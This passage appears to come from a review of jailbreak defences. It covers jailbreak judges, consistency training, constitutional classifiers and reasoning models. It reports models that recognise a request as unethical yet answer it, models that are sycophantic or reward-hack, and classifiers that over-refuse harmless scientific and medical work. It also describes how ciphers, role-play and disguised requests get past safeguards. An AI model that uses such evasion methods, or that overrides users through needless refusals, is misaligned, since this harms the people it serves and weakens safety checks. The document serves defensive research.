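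The model that applies the instructions also matters. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran StrongREJECT on the same 330 responses with a newer Qwen model. Its F1 score, which here combines the share of real successes it finds with the share of its reported successes that are real, was 85.0%, compared with 37.5% in the test by Huang and colleagues. The scoring rule alone therefore did not cause the poor result in the earlier test. The JADES judge, which breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best in Mu's comparison, with 95.2% accuracy.

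Accuracy alone doesn't show how a judge distorts a success rate. If α is the true rate, *T* the share of real successes that the judge finds and *F* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected reported rate is

$$T\alpha + F(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two models. On the first, the judge correctly flags 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, so the reported rate is 60%. On the second, it correctly flags 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, so the reported rate is 46%. The second model looks much safer, even though the true rates are equal and the judge is 80% accurate on both.

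Recent judges can also understate success. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested a combination of three automated judges on 600 labelled responses and found that it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes. With those error rates, a true success rate of 50% would appear as about 39%, but a true rate of 2% would appear as about 4%. False successes also accumulate over repeated attempts. If the errors were independent, 50 harmless responses to the same request would produce at least one false success 69% of the time.

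Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested automated judges on 596 labelled responses. A dedicated classifier identified 97.4% of the successful attacks, but it also counted enough failed attacks as successes to inflate the success rate by about a sixth. Three general chat models counted fewer failed attacks as successes, but identified only 6% to 65% of the successful ones.

### Judging answers to disguised requests

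Rephrasing and role-play create a further problem, because the disguise can change what the model is answering. Suppose a customer uses an allegory about a fox among hens to ask the bookshop's assistant who committed the murder. The assistant may reply with a story about foxes. A judge that checks for refusals would count this as a success, although the customer has learned nothing. If the assistant instead writes that the hens should fear whoever prunes the roses, it has revealed that the gardener did it, but a judge that checks for a name could miss this.

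Huang and colleagues found evidence of the first mistake when they retested 11 jailbreaks on 12 models. Some had much lower success rates than originally reported, especially those that restate a request, split it up or revise it repeatedly. The final prompt sometimes no longer asked for what the original had, so the model answered without providing the forbidden content. Many synonym attacks on classifiers also changed the meaning of the original text.

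Automated judges can also miss harmful responses. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, a 2025 study of changes in tense and language, two experts checked 270 responses and found that the judge had missed 26 harmful ones, mostly because the harm was subtle, and wrongly flagged 10. Xu and colleagues found that judges rely too much on phrases such as "sure" and misclassify harmful content in fictional settings such as films.

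A judge that sees only the original request and the response can more easily check whether the attacker got what they wanted, but it may lack the context to understand an answer written as a metaphor. Showing it the disguised prompt supplies that context, but the disguise may mislead the judge too. The poetry study also used a lenient standard, so its success rates are better evidence that verse weakens refusal than that poems extract usable instructions.

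### The jailbreak tax

Judging whether dangerous instructions would work takes expertise, and testing them would be dangerous. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by using a system prompt or extra training to make models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems and multiple-choice biology questions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they instead reworded mathematics problems to mention things like bombs, which triggered the model's own refusals. To check whether the odd wording itself caused mistakes, they used matching problems about things like unicorns.

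They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and measured accuracy on the questions that the models answered. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before}-\text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}.$$

The largest loss of accuracy was 92%, on mathematics, which would reduce a model that normally solves 94% of the problems to solving about 7.5%. The worst losses came from attacks in which another model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. Placing many examples of compliance in the prompt reduced accuracy only slightly, but that attack often failed to get an answer. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rewriting attacks obtained answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. An attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy fell. The largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, lost about as much accuracy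 as the smaller ones.

A year later, researchers at Anthropic reached a different conclusion about stronger models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to five sets of multiple-choice questions in biology and other sciences. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy across all jailbreaks and tests, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length.

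| Test | Haiku 4.5, plain | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, plain | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Virology | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| DNA cloning | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

Much of the difference between these models comes from how well they decode ciphers. Stronger models could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and in a sample of transcripts, successful decoding was closely associated with correct answers. Role-play and injected instructions need no decoding, and for these the loss was below 10% even on Claude Sonnet 4, a mid-range model.

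The two studies also used different attacks. Zhu and colleagues inserted each question into a fixed template or encoded it by a fixed rule, so a model that could read the prompt still had all the information. In the earlier study, the rewriting attacks that did the most damage had another model compose the prompt. Nikolić and colleagues told that model to change the context but not the question, though the new context could still distract the target. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for an answer, such as telling the model to decode the question first, and kept the best result for each jailbreak. This imitates an attacker who tunes the prompt, and it makes the measured loss smaller than it would be with a single fixed way of asking.

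The results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Both studies found that some attacks barely reduce a model's performance, and neither tested rewriting attacks on a model as capable as Opus 4.6. Developers cannot count on a large loss of performance for protection, at least when the attack leaves the question intact and the model can read it. However, the newer evidence covers only Anthropic's models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past the filters the company uses in practice.

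Jailbreaks may still reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues had a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training carry out biology research tasks as an agent, using tools and delegating work. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% on the multiple-choice tests. The researchers adapted the attacks to this setting themselves, and a skilled attacker might lose less performance.

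Even a correct answer adds little to the danger if the attacker could easily have found it elsewhere. For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, which makes responses easy to check and safe to publish. A full score therefore shows that the model failed to refuse, but not that the attacker gained more than some saved time. To measure that gain, researchers would have to compare people using a jailbroken model with people using only ordinary sources.

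## Can models ignore disguises and still respond to meaning?

The same edit can disguise a request or change what it asks for, and the edit's wording doesn't show which. Suppose there is a film of the bookshop's detective novel. The assistant refuses to tell a customer who the murderer is, and the customer then asks who it is in the film. If the film keeps the novel's ending, the words "in the film" are only a disguise, and the assistant should refuse again. If the film has a different murderer, the customer is asking for something else, and the assistant can answer.

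To state the problem formally, let $f(x)$ be a model's decision to answer or refuse the request *x*, and let *g* be an edit to the request. A good defence satisfies

$$f(g(x)) = f(x)$$

for every *g* that only disguises the request, but lets the decision change when *g* turns a forbidden request into a permitted one. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the equation invariance. Other edits should change the output in a matching way, which they call equivariance and write as $f(g(x)) = g'(f(x))$, where $f(x)$ now stands for the whole answer. If *g* changes a request for a cake recipe from four people to eight, *g′* doubles the quantities.

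Invariance alone is easy to achieve, because a model that refuses every request satisfies the first equation for every edit. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend training for consistency and ordinary performance together.

### Fickle and obstinate errors

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, measured two kinds of error in text classifiers. They call an error fickle when a model changes its answer although the right answer hasn't changed, and obstinate when a model keeps its answer although the right answer has changed. Jia and Liang had called these weaknesses oversensitivity and overstability. A chat model makes a fickle error when it answers a forbidden request because of a disguise, and an obstinate error when it refuses a harmless request because the request resembles a forbidden one.

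One of their tasks was to decide whether two questions are duplicates. A BERT model correctly labeled a question about the difference between analog and digital systems and a rewording of it as duplicates. When the researchers replaced "digital" with "digitized", the model no longer labeled the pair as duplicates. When they instead replaced "difference" with "sameness", which reverses the question, the model still labeled the pair as duplicates, and its confidence rose from 92.2% to 97.6%.

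The team then trained models while randomly replacing words with synonyms at every step, so that the models would learn to ignore such changes. The table shows how often synonym attacks caused fickle errors in BERT and how often antonym attacks caused obstinate ones.

| Task | Training | Synonym attacks | Antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Entailment | With synonyms | 10.6% | 63.3% |
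| Entailment | Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| Duplicate questions | Ordinary | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| Duplicate questions | With synonyms | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Duplicate questions | Balanced | 15.7% | 16.2% |

Training with synonyms made the model much less fickle and somewhat more obstinate. The same happened with a related model, RoBERTa, whose obstinate errors on entailment rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. Chen and colleagues argue that this happens because a synonym can move a sentence's representation further than an antonym does, so a model that learns to ignore all changes up to a certain size also ignores some that alter the meaning.

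Balanced training uses both kinds of altered sentence. If $x_{\text{syn}}$ is a version of *x* with synonyms and $x_{\text{ant}}$ a version with an antonym, the most successful variant adds the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\; d(x,x_{\text{syn}}) + m - d(x,x_{\text{ant}})\big),$$

where *d* is the distance between two representations, from 0 to 1, and *m* is a margin, which the researchers set to 1. With distances of 0.2 to the synonym version and 0.3 to the antonym version, the penalty is 0.9. Training reduces it by pulling the first pair together and pushing the second pair apart. Both kinds of error became rarer than after ordinary training, and accuracy on unaltered text hardly changed. But the synonym attacks still succeeded more than twice as often as after training with synonyms alone.

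The trade-off can be avoided. An older method, which trains on sentences altered to fool the model, cut BERT's fickle errors on entailment to 21.7% and left its obstinate errors at 56.5%, about where they started. On duplicate questions, it reduced both. The antonym figures also count some correct answers as errors, because swapping in an antonym doesn't always change the right answer. For example, the speaker is proposing to go out in both "the weather is great, we should go out" and "the weather is bad, we should go out."

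### Training on the model's own answers

When a chat model refuses a plain request, its refusal is also the right response to a disguised version of that request. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of using this idea to train models against jailbreaks and sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's opinion even when it is wrong.

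In the output version, the model first answers the plain prompt. The researchers then add the disguise to the prompt and train the model to give the same answer. Because the model writes the answers itself, the developer doesn't have to write new ones whenever the rules change, and the model doesn't learn from the answers of a weaker predecessor.

The activation version works on representations instead of answers. Let $h_{t,l}$ be the representation of token *t* at layer *l*, and let $h^{0}_{t,l}$ be the same quantity in the model before training. Training reduces the average of

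$$\big\lVert h_{t,l}(x_{\text{disguised}}) - h^{0}_{t,l}(x_{\text{plain}})\big\rVert^{2}$$

over all layers and over the tokens that both prompts share at the end. Suppose the plain prompt is "What is 2 + 2?" and the other begins with "I like the answer 5". The model learns to represent the words of the sum as though it had never read the opinion. Unlike activation capping, which corrects representations while the model runs, this changes the model's weights.

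The researchers first tested whether matching representations could help at all by copying the representations of the plain prompt into a small Gemma model while it processed the biased prompt. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion on 86% of questions, up from 49%.

For jailbreaks, the team took harmful requests from HarmBench and disguised them in several ways, including role-play and added text. They kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, leaving 830 to 1,330 examples per model. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with its written reasoning turned off. It includes two other methods, one that trains on refusals written by an older Gemini model and one that rewards the refusal while penalising the compliant answer.

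| Training | ClearHarm attacks that succeeded | WildGuardTest attacks that succeeded | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Output version | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation version | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Older model's refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Reward and penalty | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |

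The output version nearly eliminated the ClearHarm attacks, but afterwards the model refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. It had apparently learned, in part, to treat the style as a reason to refuse. This is unsurprising, because every disguised prompt in the training data contained a request the model should refuse. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in harmless prompts that look harmful would fix this, but they didn't test it because they wanted to compare the methods in isolation. The measurements of over-refusal are rough, since they come from only 86 and 105 prompts.

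Sycophancy changed much less on this model, which already resisted a user's wrong suggestion in 86.0% of cases. The output version raised this rate to 89.2% and the activation version raised it to 86.7%. Accuracy on the same questions without a suggestion fell from 90.3% to 89.1% with the output version and 87.8% with the activation version. Gains were larger on the open model Gemma 3 27B, where resistance rose from 67.8% to about 80% with either version.

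### How consistency training can backfire

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, June 2026) compared the two versions with two new ones. One matches the model's attention weights, and the other matches the internal states of the small networks in each layer. The attention version did best on jailbreaks, averaged over five open models, though its lead over the activation version was within the margin of error. The output version did best against forced openings, where it removed the attack's effect entirely. The other versions didn't help there, because the forced words come after the prompt and those versions train only on tokens that the plain and altered prompts share.

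These rankings differ from those of Irpan and colleagues, and one pair of results is hard to reconcile. Both teams applied the output version to Gemma 3 27B and tested it on ClearHarm requests. Attack success fell from 76.4% to 11.0% in the 2025 study but went from 49% to 51% in the 2026 study. The success rates before training differed, so the two tests were not identical. Gautam and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, and they note that retraining the full model might give different results.

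Training against one problem can also make another worse. Some Gemma models write increasingly distressed answers when a user keeps rejecting their work. Gautam and colleagues used the output version to train Gemma 3 27B to stay calm, and its frustration score fell from 4.50 to 0.54 out of 10. But the jailbreak success rate rose from 49% to 87%. The researchers think the model learned to keep cooperating under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

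Another danger is that the plain answer may be bad. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency methods to 108 open models deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score its work, but amplified sycophancy. Pres and colleagues, who otherwise argue for much more consistency training, cite this result as a warning. Irpan and colleagues avoided the problem by training only on prompts where the plain answer was safe, but developers must check those answers to do this.

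A model trained to copy good answers may still learn to ignore context it should use. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested this with multiple-choice questions and hints such as "I believe the answer is B". They trained two small models with four consistency methods, then gave the models correct and wrong hints on questions they had got wrong without a hint. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint on more than half of these questions. After training, they followed correct and wrong hints far less often, and the two decreases differed by at most 7 percentage points.

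About 80% of the hints in training were wrong, so ignoring all of them was a good strategy. The researchers tried to correct for this by using training answers that took into account whether the hint was right. The models then benefited more from correct hints but also followed more wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues point to another study in which models trained by reinforcement learning, with hints that were right half the time, still benefited from correct hints.

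The protection also depended on the hint's position. In training, the hint always came before the question. When the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, the activation and attention versions removed less than a tenth of the errors it caused. The models also still had the mechanism that made them follow hints. Resetting a few attention heads known to carry hints to the answer corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. A hint in a quiz is much simpler than a jailbreak, and both models were small, so these numbers don't carry over directly to jailbreaks. But they show that a model can pass a test with only misleading context without having learned to judge context.

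### Classifiers that check prompts and answers

A developer can also leave the model as it is and have other models screen its prompts and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, which Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier reads the prompt, and another reads the answer as the model writes it. The second has an easier task than a model that must recognize a disguised request, because a useful answer usually has to state the forbidden information.

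The classifiers learn from a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden subjects written in ordinary language. In chemistry, for instance, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids help with acquiring restricted ones. A model without refusal training writes prompts and answers on all the subjects. The developers then translate and paraphrase them and apply known jailbreaks, so the classifiers train on the same content in many disguises. Because the list includes harmless subjects close to the forbidden ones, the classifiers also train on small changes that determine whether content is permitted, much as in balanced training.

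After every token, the answer classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. After an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody had got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. However, that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

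Anthropic then trained a more practical version, which refused over 95% of a new set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. It refused an additional 0.38% of real user traffic and used 23.7% more computing power. The reassuring result from human attackers and the small increase in refusals of real user traffic therefore come from different systems.

### A cheaper system that reads the whole exchange

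*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found weaknesses in this design. An answer can look innocent to a classifier that hasn't seen the prompt, as with the bookshop customer's code about rain. Anthropic therefore replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt.

This cost 50% more, so the company next put a small classifier in front of a larger one. The small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier, so it can raise many false alarms without causing refusals. In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to representations that the guarded model already computes, much like the Latent Guard detector. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system then combines the probe's score with the larger classifier's.

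The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
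| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The gain in security is less certain than the impressive, easily measured fall in cost, because successful attacks were so rare. If the last system had the same vulnerability rate as the second, 198,000 independent attempts would find at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. Even at the first system's rate, that would happen about 12% of the time. The questions, rewards and guarded models also changed between rounds.

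Whether an attack is found depends on who is looking and for how long. Testers attacked the last system for about 1,700 hours and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find and was not a universal jailbreak. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system either, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

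The refusal rate of 0.05% (one request in 2,000) is low, but it is an average over all of a model's users, most of whom never ask about toxins or pathogens. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did, so the refusals probably fall mainly on people who work in these fields.

### Reasoning about the rules before answering

Reasoning models have a chance to work out what a disguised request means before they respond to it. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to recall the company's written safety policy in its intermediate reasoning steps and apply it to the request. Because the policy describes what an answer may contain, however the request is worded, a model that reasons from it could in principle refuse a harmful request written as a poem and still explain how to kill a computer process.

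Reasoning doesn't automatically protect a model, though. In *The Cost of Thinking*, Yang (2026) tested four small Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, which allows a fair comparison because nothing else about the model changes. The table shows how often an automated attack that gradually improves a readable prompt succeeded on requests from AdvBench. For the last column, Yang began the model's reasoning with a statement that it would first check whether the request was safe.

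| Model size (parameters) | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning on, with safety check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 82.9% | 97.1% | 97.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 91.9% | 98.1% | 73.0% |
| 4 billion | 49.2% | 70.8% | 5.0% |
| 8 billion | 22.9% | 40.2% | 0.0% |

Reasoning also made the models more vulnerable to most of the other attacks. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, however, an attack that uses examples of compliance succeeded 55.2% of the time with reasoning, down from 75.6% without it. Yang found even larger differences between DeepSeek's reasoning models and ordinary chat models of similar size, but the two groups were also trained differently, so the extra risk may not come from reasoning.

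In successful attacks, the models tended to write very long reasoning and to justify their answers as educational. They often wrote that the request was illegal or unethical and then answered it anyway. In these cases the models had read the request correctly, so the reasoning had no misreading to correct. The open models in *Self-Jailbreaking* gave similar justifications.

The safety check uses the same tendency that makes forced openings dangerous, but to make the model careful. It didn't help the smallest model against this attack, perhaps because that model couldn't carry out the check it had announced. Attack success rates also don't measure how many harmless requests a model would refuse because of such a cautious opening.

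### Robustness in late 2026

Leading developers now combine these defences. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits new training of the model. It also uses classifiers and looks for misuse afterwards, so some requests that the model does not refuse may still fail. According to OpenAI's safety overview, the improvement also holds over longer sequences of messages and actions, which give context attacks more opportunities.

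The 8.5% average doesn't show how much retrying would help an attacker, or whether rephrasing, role-play or long conversations account for most of the failures.

Some of OpenAI's newer safeguards use information beyond any single prompt. The company has improved their ability to consider several conversations together, which could help against requests split into harmless parts. It is also more cautious with accounts it considers higher-risk, so the same prompt can get different responses depending on who sends it.

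Anthropic has accepted more false alarms in return for security. In its September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It also says the model's cybersecurity classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses, because the model's greater abilities called for a wider safety margin. The classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5's.

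It is hard to tell how much safeguards inconvenience users. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early estimate from Anthropic that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without the safeguards switching to a fallback, and adds that the filters seemed quite sensitive. Up to 5% of sessions is far more than the 0.05% of requests that the weapons classifiers refused on an earlier model, although the two figures count different things and the newer safeguards cover more subjects. Fable 5's refusals of medical exam questions suggest that specialists can be affected even more.

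Finding no "critical" jailbreaks also does not rule out less severe ones, which would rank lower on the severity scale Anthropic has drafted with partner organisations. People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken the model's safeguards with a prompt shortly after its release in June 2026, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.
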